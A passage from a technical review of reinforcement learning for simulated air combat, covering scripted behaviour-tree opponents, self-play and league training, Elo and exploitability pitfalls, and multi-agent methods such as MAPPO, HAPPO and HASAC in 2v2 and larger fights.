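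BVR Gym's duel opponent uses a behaviour tree, which arranges rules by priority. A *condition* node checks a fact, such as whether a missile is approaching, and an *action* node gives a command. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and stops when one fails, so an action placed after a condition runs only if the condition holds. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, so earlier branches take priority.

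Here is an invented tree for a long-range opponent. A fallback at the top connects four branches, and the program starts again from the first one at every decision:

1. If a missile is approaching, turn away from it.
2. If the aircraft's own missile still needs guidance, keep the radar on the target.
3. If the target is in range and a missile remains, fire.
4. Fly towards the target.

While the two aircraft are far apart, the first three conditions fail and the opponent flies towards the agent. Once in range, it fires, and from the next decision it guides its missile. If the agent then fires back, the first condition is met and the opponent turns away, leaving its own missile without guidance.

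An agent can exploit this order of priorities by firing from so far away that its missile will never arrive. The opponent will still turn away, and the agent can then chase it with a second missile. A pilot who judged the first missile harmless would carry on. Putting guidance above evasion removes this weakness, but the opponent then holds its course while a missile flies at it.

Good scripts also take a long time to write because developers have to elicit the rules from experienced pilots (Strand, 2023). Some researchers use stronger hand-made opponents. In *Mastering air combat game with deep reinforcement learning*, Zhu, Kuang and colleagues compared their agent with finite-state machines, which switch between fixed behaviours, and with a predictive game tree, which looks ahead at possible moves. They criticise an earlier study for not benchmarking against an expert system.

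### An agent that beats only its script

Ranking agents by their scores against one scripted opponent can be misleading. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two agents with the same configuration, one trained only against a baseline program and the other with self-play. Over 20 matches, the first agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, a much bigger margin than the self-play agent's. But it lost to the self-play agent by an average of 14.3 to 0.7.

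Sun and Tan's test of one policy in five aircraft has the same limitation, because it used a single fixed opponent. BVR Sim includes several other scripted opponents, so testing the frozen policy against them would take little extra work.

### Latest copies and frozen copies

In the simplest form of self-play, the same current policy flies both aircraft. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) used this design, and both sides shared networks and stored experience. The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the fights stay roughly even. Pierron and Lahire describe the result as an evolving curriculum that needs no handcrafted opponents.

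In self-play, returns stop measuring progress. If one side's gain is always the other's loss and neither has a better starting position, two copies of the same policy each have an expected return of zero at any skill level. In the 2021 study, where the rewards did not have to cancel out, the two sides finished with returns of −387.52 and −382.57, which shows that they were evenly matched but not that either could fight well.

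The constantly changing opponent can also make learning unstable, because a tactic may stop working soon after the agent learns it. Many researchers therefore freeze the opponent for a while:

1. Copy the current policy and stop the copy from learning.
2. Train the agent against the copy for a fixed number of steps, or until it stops improving.
3. Replace the copy with the newly trained policy and repeat.

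Greco's dogfighting agents trained in a similar way. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses the name "Arms Race" for a version in which each generation trains only against its immediate predecessor. The agent can then overfit to that one opponent and forget how to beat older ones, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, adds that one side may collapse or the strategies may cycle.

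### Three strategies in a circle

Suppose a long-range fight allows only three strategies. A stays out of reach until its opponent has run out of missiles, then attacks. B fires from long range. C rushes in to shoot from close up. A usually beats B, because B's long-range shots miss. B usually beats C, which flies straight into B's missiles. C usually beats A, because C can get close to A with all its missiles left. The table below gives invented win rates, in per cent, for the strategy at the start of each row.

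| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 50 |

An agent that starts with B and trains against its latest copy will first learn A, which beats B 80% of the time. It will then learn C to beat A, and return to B to beat C, so it ends where it started after three generations that each beat the one before.

An *Elo rating*, a system from chess, can make this look like steady progress. It gives each player one number and predicts a win rate from the lead D in rating points:

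expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 241 points. If the researcher rates each generation only against the one before, starting at 1,000, the ratings are

B: 1,000 → A: 1,241 → C: 1,482 → B: 1,722

The last rating predicts that the new B will beat the old B in about 98% of fights, but the two are identical, so the true figure is 50%.

If every strategy fights every other one, the false rise disappears, but the ratings don't show the cycle. Each of the three strategies wins half its fights overall, so they all get the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50 to 50 split between any two strategies, when the real results are 80 to 20. A study that reports Elo should also include a full table of win rates, which shows the cycle.

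This also matters when Elo scores are used to select training opponents. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), the agent with the highest Elo score after each round joins the pool of possible opponents. If several agents have similar ratings but beat each other in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), this rule could leave out the opponent that the next agent most needs to train against.

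Cycles don't always ruin training against the latest copy. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether the current policy was a sufficient opponent in a strategy game with rewards only at the end, and its agent reached superhuman play. Whether the same approach works for an air-combat task depends on the weapons, aircraft and rules, so researchers have to test it.

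### Keeping old opponents

*Fictitious self-play* trains a new policy against opponents from a pool of past policies. In the common version, the program draws an opponent uniformly at random for each episode and adds the new policy to the pool once its training ends.

In the example, the pool starts with B, and the agent learns A. Against a pool of B and A, strategy A wins 65% of its fights, C wins 50% and B wins 35%, so the agent learns A again rather than switching to C. After it learns A once more, the pool contains one B and three As, and C becomes the best choice, winning 65% of its fights. Over many generations, the three strategies approach equal shares of the pool. An agent that picked A, B or C at random with equal probability would win half its fights against any opponent.

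This balance is a property of the pool as a whole. The newest policy is a best response to its predecessors, and it may be a single strategy that loses 80% of its fights against something else. If a study uses fictitious self-play but tests only the last policy, we can't assume that policy is as robust as the pool.

Drawing opponents evenly also wastes time on opponents that are too weak to teach the agent anything. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* makes the draw depend on x, the agent's win rate against each opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two formulas for the weights:

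hard opponents: (1 − x)^p

even opponents: x(1 − x)

The exponent p sets how strongly the first formula favours hard opponents. The table shows how often the agent would meet each of three opponents, with p = 2.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | Hard opponents | Even opponents | Even opponents, with 10% equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 15.7% |
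| 50% | 33.3% | 21.6% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 78.1% | 13.8% | 15.7% |

With the first formula, the agent spends most of its time losing, which may teach it little. With the second, it would never again meet an opponent it had a zero win rate against, even though that opponent had exposed a serious weakness. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses the second formula with two safeguards. It gives every opponent an equal chance in 10% of the draws, as shown in the last column, and it estimates the win rate from the last 32 games with a Beta(1, 1) prior. With this prior, the estimate is 1/34 instead of zero even after 32 straight losses, and a new opponent starts at one half, which gives it the highest possible weight.

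*League training* adds opponents trained to find weaknesses. The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Its *main agents* learned to beat the whole population. *Main exploiters* learned to beat the current main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared across the league. In the three-strategy example, an exploiter facing a main agent that plays A would learn C, and the main agent would have to deal with C before training ended. The disadvantage is the extra computation needed to train every exploiter.

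### Exploitability

*Exploitability* measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. For an even fight, with a draw counted as half a win, one simple definition is

exploitability of π = (highest win rate any opponent can achieve against π) − 50%

In the example, A, B and C each have an exploitability of 30 percentage points, and the equal random mix has zero. A pair of policies with zero exploitability is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form for one-against-one combat. The *minimax value* of the fight is the best expected return a player can guarantee against any opponent. It may not be zero if one side has a better aircraft or starting position.

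Researchers can't test a policy against every possible opponent, so they estimate its exploitability by training an attacker. They freeze the policy, train a new agent only to beat it, then freeze that agent too and measure its win rate in new fights. If the attacker wins 70%, the policy's exploitability is at least 20 points, apart from sampling error, and a better-trained attacker might show that it is higher. An attacker that wins less than half its fights may have trained badly, so several attackers with different random seeds and starting policies give a better estimate than one.

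Wang, Ji and colleagues report in *Dogfight Advantage Occupancy Method Based on Imperfect Information Self-Play* that their algorithm can converge to a Nash equilibrium on a high-fidelity F-16 platform. This is a much stronger result than a high win rate, because it means no opponent could do better than the minimax value against the learned policy. Training new opponents to exploit the final policy would test this directly. A learning curve that levels off would not be enough, since two copies of an agent stuck in the same habits can also produce one.

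### Three generations of dogfighters

In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022) used fictitious self-play for a one-against-one dogfight between simulated F-16s. A high-level policy chose the throttle and how fast to roll and pitch, and a separately trained controller moved the control surfaces. An aircraft lost if it flew into a 3 km cone in front of its opponent's nose. The policy received a reward only at the end, with 100 points for shooting down the opponent and −100 for being shot down or leaving the permitted altitudes.

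The opponent pool began with one scripted aircraft that flew straight and level. The first generation trained against it until the generation's reward stopped rising, then joined the pool. The second generation drew its opponents evenly from the script and the first generation, and the third drew evenly from the script and both earlier generations. The table gives the percentage win rates for each pair over 64 fights.

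| Policy | Against level flight | Against 1st generation | Against 2nd generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st generation | 85.9 | – | – |
| 2nd generation | 95.3 | 87.5 | – |
| 3rd generation | 93.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 |

Each generation clearly beat the earlier ones, with no sign of a cycle among these policies. The third generation won 50 out of 64 against the first, somewhat fewer than the second generation's 56. Chai and colleagues explain that a policy trained against a whole pool may give up some wins against one member to do better overall, but the difference could also be chance.

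They treat the first generation as the version without self-play, and conclude from the later generations' win rates above 75% that self-play outperforms simple reinforcement learning. But the first generation had trained only against an aircraft that never turned. A fairer comparison would be with an agent trained for the same total time against a capable script or a varied set of scripts.

The training also seems to have stopped early. Chai and colleagues define convergence as the point where a new policy improves little on those in the pool. Yet the third generation beat the second in 84.4% of fights, and a fourth might have beaten the third just as easily.

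### Self-play with noisy observations

*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (Tasbas, Sahin and Ure, 2023) studies dogfights in which the agent receives the opponent's position and direction with random errors. Its simulator is much simpler than JSBSim. The aircraft move on a flat plane at 4 to 8 metres per second, and a fight lasts at most 200 steps. An aircraft wins by getting behind its opponent, within 100 metres, and pointing its nose closely enough at it.

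Every 50,000 steps, the program replaced the opponent with a frozen copy of the agent. The opponent also took a random action with probability λ. In 1,000 test fights per setting, each self-play agent faced an agent that was trained without self-play and that it had not faced before.

| λ in training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 726 | 99 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 758 | 109 | 133 |
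| 0.9 | 574 | 309 | 117 |

All four agents won far more fights than they lost. Tasbas and colleagues conclude that less random training opponents produced better agents. They base this on win probabilities that exclude ties, which were 88%, 88%, 87% and 65%. The drop at λ = 0.9 is clear, but the first three settings are too close to rank. Across all 1,000 fights, including ties, the agent with λ = 0.5 won slightly more often than the one with λ = 0.

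These results come from only one test opponent, so they have the same weakness as a score against one script. The study also does not specify how the opponent flew while the agent without self-play was training. If that opponent flew poorly, the agent would be easy to beat.

The study's other method, *state stacking*, gives the network several consecutive observations so it can average out the errors. In training without self-play, using eight observations instead of one raised the best score from 44.17 to 70.47 at a high noise level, but made no useful difference at the lowest noise levels.

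### A newer agent and its win rates

Recent studies combine self-play with many other techniques. *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* (2025) used a six-degree-of-freedom F-16 model and an improved form of self-play. It also used a network with memory and delayed inputs, and trained it with expert strategies, a curiosity reward and tasks of increasing difficulty. The agent won more than 90% of fights against classical single-agent methods and, on average, more than 75% against humans in a simulator with a 3D display.

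The human opponents make this a broader test than Chai and colleagues' tournament, since people can change tactics when they notice the agent's habits. How much they could exploit the agent depends on how many fights each had to study it. We also can't tell from the two win rates how much of the improvement came from self-play, because the expert strategies and easier early tasks could account for a lot of it. Researchers would have to retrain the agent with one component removed at a time to separate their effects.

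### Mixing scripts and self-play

Scripted opponents are most useful at the start of training, because two untrained copies that keep crashing learn little from each other. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore began with an aircraft that flew to random points, then used one that targeted the agent, and then moved to self-play and a league of mixed behaviours. Switching opponents in stages can be risky, however, and Zhu and colleagues warn of *plasticity loss*, in which a network that has settled on one task has difficulty learning the next.

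Later in training, policies from outside the agent's history add variety. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent faced its past versions 75% of the time and a fixed league of 20 policies otherwise. Four of those policies had learned only to fly fast laps and ignored their rivals, which made them aggressive and risky opponents. According to the study, self-play alone would miss the situations they create because the agent's past versions have similar tendencies. By the end of training there were about 55 past versions. If the draws within each group were even, the agent then faced any one of them about 1.4% of the time and any one league policy 1.25% of the time.

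For air combat, a similar mix might include BVR Sim's straight-line and standoff scripts. Neither is likely to win many fights, but an agent trained only against aggressive copies of itself may never have had to chase an aircraft that avoids combat. Keeping a few scripts in the pool also helps prevent the agent from forgetting how to beat simple opponents.

Once a script is used in training, however, it no longer tests how the agent handles an unfamiliar opponent. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* avoids this problem by training with scripted opponents and self-play, then testing against six other opponents not used in training. An air-combat study could likewise reserve its tactical script, for example, until all training has finished.

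### What self-play cannot discover

Self-play can only find behaviour that the simulator makes possible. Tasbas and colleagues' aircraft cannot climb or dive, so training cannot teach them to trade height for speed. In Chai and colleagues' simulator, an aircraft loses by entering the cone, so it cannot learn to evade a missile in flight. If a flaw in the simulator makes an unrealistic manoeuvre effective, both copies can learn to use it, and their evenly matched fights will not reveal the flaw.

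The learned tactics also depend on how the simulated aircraft responds. When Chai and colleagues replaced the trained controller with a conventional one, the third-generation policy's win rate against an opponent in level flight fell from 93.8% to 57.8%. Against the first-generation policy, which kept the trained controller, it won only 50% of engagements. The aircraft turned more slowly with the conventional controller, so two extra generations of self-play gave the policy no advantage over the first generation in a more agile aircraft.

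Rewards also limit the search. *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes how fights often end in stalemate once both agents have learned to evade, leaving them little to learn from. Raising the reward for a kill can make the agents reckless, and raising the penalty for a crash can make them avoid combat. The study instead limits the expected rate of crashes and structural overloads and has the agent maximise its reward within that constraint.

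Chai and colleagues' third-generation policy had the opposite problem. It attacked so aggressively that fights between two copies sometimes ended with both aircraft shot down. Training did not favor a draw in which both aircraft survive over this outcome, because they model the fight as a zero-sum game and, by symmetry, both results are worth zero to each side.

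## Moving from one aircraft to two per side

In a 2v2 fight, each aircraft has a partner as well as two opponents. If the partner is also learning, its behaviour changes during training, just as an opponent's does in self-play. Suppose an agent learns to attack from the left because its partner usually attacks from the right. If the partner's next update makes it favour the left too, the agent's tactic stops working even though its own policy has not changed.

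A single network that commands both aircraft would avoid this problem. But BVR Sim has 4,050 possible commands per aircraft, so the network would have to select from 4,050², or about 16.4 million, combinations at each decision. Both aircraft would also need a constant link to the network in flight.

Two aircraft can also waste effort on the same target. Suppose an aircraft has a 60% chance of shooting down one enemy and a 40% chance against the other, and each kill earns 200 points. If both aircraft attack the easier enemy, they shoot it down 84% of the time, and each earns 84 points on average. An aircraft that switches to the harder enemy earns 80 on average. Agents rewarded for their own kills will therefore both attack the easier enemy, although splitting up would produce 1.0 kills on average instead of 0.84.

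In Light Aircraft Game's DualCombat tasks, the agents have to solve this themselves. None of the reward terms Cao describes depends on the partner's position or target.

### Sharing the reward for a kill

*Multi-agent credit assignment* means working out how much each agent contributed to a team's result. Suppose blue 1 attacks the last enemy. Blue 2 can stay away safely, which leaves blue 1 with a 40% chance of a kill, or draw the enemy's attention, which raises that chance to 70% but gives blue 2 a 10% chance of being shot down.

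With LAG's 200 points for a kill and −200 for being shot down, a successful attack in which both survive could earn blue 1 and blue 2:

- 200 and 0 with individual rewards
- 200 and 100 if each agent also receives half of its partner's reward
- 200 each if both receive the team's total

The table shows blue 2's average reward for each choice.

| Blue 2's choice | Individual | Half-shared | Fully shared |
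|---|---|---|---|
| Support blue 1 | −20 | 50 | 120 |
| Stay away | 0 | 40 | 80 |

With individual rewards, blue 2 learns to stay away. It learns to help only if it receives more than a third of its partner's reward.

However, sharing also makes blue 2's reward depend on blue 1's luck. If the two outcomes are independent, blue 2 would need about 54 fights with each choice for the 40-point advantage of supporting to be twice its standard error. Blue 2 also earns 80 points on average for doing nothing, so it may keep doing nothing and become what researchers call a "lazy agent".

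*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study by Selmonaj's group, measured the effect of sharing rewards between teammates in 2v2 dogfights on a flat plane. Each team had one agile aircraft with rockets and a cannon and one slower aircraft with only a cannon. Against scripted opponents, agents trained with individual rewards did best and those with half-shared rewards did worst. With individual rewards, each type of aircraft earned about 1 point on average. With sharing, the agile aircraft earned more and the slower one less, and the study suggests the slower aircraft may have become lazy.

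The study also tested penalising an aircraft for being hit by its partner, in addition to the usual penalty for the aircraft that fired. Friendly fire became less common, but the agents fought more cautiously and drew more often.

Dantas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sharing rewards. In their early trials, agents with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, so the team switched to a shared reward. They describe these trials as qualitative, not a controlled comparison, so the measured dogfight result is stronger evidence, though it covers only one sharing fraction in one kind of combat. Sharing probably helps more in long-range fights, where one aircraft's position can improve its partner's chances more.

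### Learning with more information than in flight

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* lets agents learn from information they won't have in flight. Each agent has a policy network, often called the *actor*, which receives only that agent's observation. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the expected return from the current situation. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that the algorithm uses the critic only during training, so the critic's input can cover the whole fight.

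The *advantage* A, calculated using the critic's estimate, measures how much better a pair of actions turned out than predicted. If the critic predicted a return of 50 and the two aircraft's actions led to an estimated 60, A is +10. A critic that sees both aircraft can link a good result to a good joint position, whereas a critic that sees only one might not distinguish that result from luck.

#### MAPPO

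Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, applies PPO's limited updates to every agent, using a central critic. It maximises

Σᵢ average of min(rᵢA, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

rᵢ = new probability of agent i's action / old probability

The *clip* function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If A is +10, ε is 0.2 and agent i chose its action with probability 0.4, raising that probability to 0.48 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a score of 12. Raising it further does not increase the score, which discourages larger policy changes in one update.

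Both aircraft use the same advantage A, so MAPPO doesn't divide the credit between them within a single fight. If blue 1 scores a hit while blue 2 flies in circles, the update makes both actions more likely. It becomes clear only over many fights that the circling made no difference.

Aircraft of the same type usually share one policy network, which learns from the experience of both. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that sharing can limit a team's score. Suppose a team scores 1 if its two aircraft choose different targets and 0 if they choose the same one. Two separate policies can score 1 every time, but a shared policy that gives both aircraft the same probabilities averages at most 0.5. In the four-agent version of this game, the shared policy's best average falls to 0.125.

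This example assumes that both agents receive identical observations. In LAG, each agent's observation includes its own position and motion, so a shared policy could learn to send the left aircraft after the left target. The limit matters most when the two aircraft are in nearly identical situations.

The central critic often makes little difference. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with *independent PPO*, whose critic receives only the agent's own observations. The two methods performed very similarly on most of 23 combat maps from the video game StarCraft II, although MAPPO won 93.8% of games and independent PPO 69.5% on a map with 27 units against 30. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, independent PPO averaged 24.00 points with two players and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and independent PPO 20.75. These games differ from air combat, but the results suggest that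 a central critic may add little for a team of two. A good MAPPO score in a 2v2 fight therefore doesn't show that the central critic helped.

#### HAPPO updates one agent at a time

MAPPO computes each agent's update as if its partner would not change. Kuba and colleagues use a small game to show how this can fail. Two agents each pick a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two, so it is positive when both numbers have the same sign. The agents' choices initially average −0.25 and 0.25, giving an expected reward of about −0.06.

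The first agent raises its average because its partner's is positive, and the second lowers its average because its partner's is negative. The update limit in the example lets each average move by 1, so the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. Each change was sensible given the partner's previous average, but both agents changed at once, so they swapped signs and the team's expected reward fell.

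HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent PPO) updates the agents one at a time in random order. In the same game, the first agent moves to 0.75. The second takes this into account and moves up to 1.25, so the expected reward rises to 0.94.

In a fight, HAPPO does this by replacing the second agent's advantage A with

M = (new probability of the first agent's action / old probability) × A

If A is +10 and the first agent's update has cut the probability of its action from 0.5 to 0.4, M is 8. The second agent therefore learns less from situations its partner is now less likely to create.

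Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure never makes the team worse. HAPPO only approximates it, with a learned critic and clipped updates. The proof also assumes that both agents share one reward and that nothing else is learning, but in self-play the opponents learn too. In Cao's unarmed 2v2 self-play run with HAPPO, the reward fell sharply several times in mid-training. Cao links these falls to an erratic critic, but the learning opponents may also have contributed.

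HAPPO probably has least to offer a team of two identical aircraft. According to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), its main benefit comes when agents have different observations or actions. The paper also notes that M gets noisier for agents later in the order, because it multiplies the ratios of all the agents before them. With two aircraft, M includes only one ratio, whereas in a team of ten, nine ratios of 1.2 would multiply the last agent's advantage by more than five.

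#### HASAC pays for variety

HASAC (heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic) also updates agents in turn, but keeps SAC's stored experience and its bonus for random choices. It maximises the expected sum of

reward + α × (H₁ + H₂)

over all decisions. H₁ and H₂ are the *entropies* of the two policies, which measure how random they are. An agent that always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among three options has an entropy of about 1.1. The *temperature* α sets how much randomness is worth.

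The bonus can stop a team from settling too early on a mediocre plan. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 5 points if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C. Each agent starts by choosing A 60% of the time. If a mismatch loses the team 10 points (a figure invented for illustration), choosing A earns −1 on average and choosing C earns −4, because the partner will rarely choose C too. Both agents therefore drift towards A, as they did under MAPPO and HAPPO, and neither then gains by switching alone.

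HASAC's result depended on the temperature, α. With α = 1, both agents still settled on A, and with α = 5, they reliably chose C together. They did so 91% of the time with α = 10 and only 56% with α = 15, because the bonus for randomness had begun to outweigh the reward. In an air-combat task, the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, and HASAC can adjust it automatically during training.

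Liu and colleagues report that HASAC performed best on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks, including LAG's cooperative tasks. In team combat, however, its stored experience includes fights flown alongside older versions of the partner, so an agent may keep learning to support its partner's old behavior.

### One learned leader or two aircraft with a shared policy

Dantas and colleagues compare two ways of using learned policies in a 2v2 long-range fight. In the first, a learned policy flies only the blue leader, while its wingman and both opponents follow rules written by experts. In the second, both blue aircraft share one learned policy against the same kind of scripted opponents.

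The F-16s start head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and stay at 25,000 feet. A behaviour tree controls each aircraft, and the learned policy replaces only the engagement branch. The policy chooses a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds. Hand-written branches handle threat reactions, collision avoidance and formation flight. An episode ends when any aircraft is lost or a higher-priority branch takes over.

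The agent observes the angles, distance and difference in airspeed for each of the four blue–red pairs and between the two blue aircraft. In the second set-up, both blue aircraft receive all of these observations, so their policies depend on sharing information in flight. Dantas and colleagues leave decentralised policies for larger formations to future work.

#### What the team reward measures

The main reward term is an average over the four blue–red pairs of

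(angle from red's nose to blue − angle from blue's nose to red) / 180°

Each pair of opposing aircraft scores 1 when blue is directly behind red, 0 when they meet head-on, and −1 when red is directly behind blue. The second term, for speed, rewards an aircraft for flying fast while it has a good angle on its nearest opponent.

Averaging over the team gives each aircraft a reason to help its partner, but it also hides which aircraft is in danger. Suppose blue 1 is behind both red aircraft, which are both behind blue 2. The pairs score 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the average is 0, the same as if all four aircraft were meeting head-on.

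The angle term doesn't reward splitting targets either. Suppose two blue aircraft fly close together towards two red ones that are 40 degrees apart. The angles from the blue aircraft's noses to the red aircraft add up to 80 degrees whether both blue aircraft point at the same red one or each points at a different one.

Neither term rewards a kill or penalises a loss, so a high reward shows good positioning but not necessarily victory.

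#### Results

Besides PPO and SAC, the study tested TD3 and A2C, which are less common in this field. TD3 learns from stored experience, as SAC does, but without SAC's bonus for randomness. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO. The study reports training times as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Algorithm | Hours, learned leader | Hours, shared policy | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
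| PPO | 6.77 ± 0.57 | 6.30 ± 0.16 | Highest in both set-ups |
| SAC | 5.72 ± 0.26 | 5.02 ± 0.31 | Stable but lower |
| TD3 | 4.74 ± 0.24 | 3.45 ± 0.10 | Rose early, then fell |
| A2C | 4.10 ± 0.25 | 3.10 ± 0.14 | Little progress |

PPO levelled off sooner with the shared policy than with the single leader, although Dantas and colleagues consider the shared task harder. They suggest that sharing a policy helped. They also attribute the shorter training times to having two learning aircraft, which provide twice as much experience per update. This extra experience may also explain why PPO levelled off sooner, even if teamwork did not improve.

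PPO and SAC also had the shortest episodes. Dantas and colleagues interpret short episodes with high rewards as decisive fights rather than early losses. Their interpretation is plausible, but an episode ends the same way whichever side loses an aircraft, and they report no win rates.

The evidence for cooperation comes from Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, who watched recordings of the PPO agents and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. Their review is useful because pilots can notice patterns that no reward term measures. It would have been more convincing if they had also watched agents trained with individual rewards, without knowing which agents were which. Two aircraft that each try to get behind the same enemies can look coordinated even if neither responds to the other.

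Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the fights are two-dimensional and that agents may overfit to opponents that never adapt. They plan to add self-play and to include a kill-probability term in the reward.

### A commander for each aircraft

Selmonaj and colleagues tested their commander policy in fights between larger teams. The policy picks one of three trained skills (engage, attack or defend) for each aircraft.

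Their 3D study uses JSBSim models of the F-16 and the slower A-4, armed only with cannons. The researchers trained the skills in one-against-one fights because they expected that observing more aircraft would add noise and hinder precise control. The final league stage improved the F-16's attack skill, which won 64% of its fights against its earlier version and lost 15%.

The commanders then train in 3v3 fights with the skills frozen. Each aircraft type has its own commander policy, which every aircraft of that type runs separately. The policy's input covers its own aircraft, the two nearest enemies and the nearest friend, while the critic's input covers the whole fight. The table gives results in per cent over 1,000 fights per condition. MA-SPO is a version of MAPPO that penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them.

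| Team | 3v3 wins / losses | 5v5 wins / losses | 10v10 wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander, MA-SPO | 90 / 7 | 87 / 9 | 83 / 11 |
| Commander, MAPPO | 88 / 9 | 82 / 12 | 80 / 13 |
| No hierarchy | 0 / 98 | 0 / 95 | 0 / 94 |

The commander policies clearly beat the non-hierarchical ones and kept winning in teams much larger than those they trained in. The comparison doesn't show why, because the policies differed in several ways that Selmonaj and colleagues chose not to test separately. The non-hierarchical policy had no separate skills or league training, and it faced strong opponents from the start instead of working up from easier ones. Each of the commander's skills had up to about 100 hours of training before the commander's own training began.

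The opponents had the same skills but no commander, and in these tests they chose attack 70% of the time, engage 20% and defend 10%, regardless of the situation. Beating them shows that choosing a skill to fit the situation is better than choosing at random. A commander could do this for each aircraft separately, without coordinating them. The MA-SPO commander chose attack in 76% of its 3v3 decisions, so a team that always attacks would be a useful extra comparison.

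#### What the flat-plane ablations add

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does test some components separately. Its commander chooses between escaping and attacking one of the nearest enemies. In the full version, the commander sees two enemies and gets a small extra reward for attacking an enemy that is close and in front of the aircraft, or for escaping when an enemy has the better position. The table gives the results of 1,000 3v3 fights per version, in per cent.

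| Commander | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 63.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| Without the extra reward | 55.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 |
| Cannot choose the target | 53.5 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Sees three enemies | 48.2 | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| Best single network for the whole team | 60.6 | 16.6 | 22.8 |

Letting the commander choose the target raised the win rate by about 10 percentage points over always attacking the nearest enemy. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that target choice matters, but it doesn't show that teammates divide targets between them. Each aircraft calls the commander separately, and the commander's input includes where a friend is and how the two aircraft are facing, but not the friend's target. The study counts how often the commander chose the nearest or second-nearest enemy, but not how often two teammates were given the same one.

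Showing the commander a third enemy reduced its win rate by more than 15 points, perhaps because the task became harder to learn. The full version and the best single network differ by only about 3 points, which could be chance.

The study also used 3v3 fights to compare three ways of training the fight policy, which controls the aircraft directly. Centralised training with decentralised execution did best. Fully independent agents did about as well in training but worse in testing, and a single network for the whole team did worst. The centrally trained aircraft of each type also shared a policy network, while each independent agent had its own, so their advantage over the independent agents could have come from shared experience instead of the central critic.

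### BVR Sim's two training runs

Sun and Tan trained MAPPO and HAPPO on a 2v2 missile task in BVR Sim for about 22.5 million steps each. The average reward rose in both runs, which shows that the simulator works with standard multi-agent software over long training runs.

Each algorithm was run only once, with a different random seed, so the gap between the two curves doesn't show which algorithm is better. Sun and Tan call the result "an integration check" and explicitly don't present it as evidence of learned coordination. They didn't test frozen policies after training. The reward could also have risen because each aircraft learned to fly and shoot better on its own. BVR Sim rewards tracking an enemy, evading missiles and surviving, and an agent can improve at all of these while ignoring its partner.

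### Testing for coordination

A team's win rate depends on each aircraft's skill and any benefit from working together. Researchers can separate the two by changing an aircraft's partner after training.

One test is to train several teams from different random seeds and then pair agents from different teams. If two teams each win 70% of their fights but the mixed pairs win only 50%, the 20-point drop shows that the partners had adapted to each other's habits. If the mixed pairs also win 70%, the agents may be ignoring their partners, or they may have learned teamwork that suits any competent partner.

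A pair of agents trained separately in 1v1 fights helps distinguish these cases. These agents need to be about as good individually as those in the team, or a drop in the win rate could just mean the replacement flies badly. The table shows invented win rates, in per cent, for three kinds of team.

| What the team learned | Original pair | Mixed pair | Two agents trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
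| Individual skill only | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Habits that suit one partner | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Teamwork that suits any partner | 70 | 68 | 50 |

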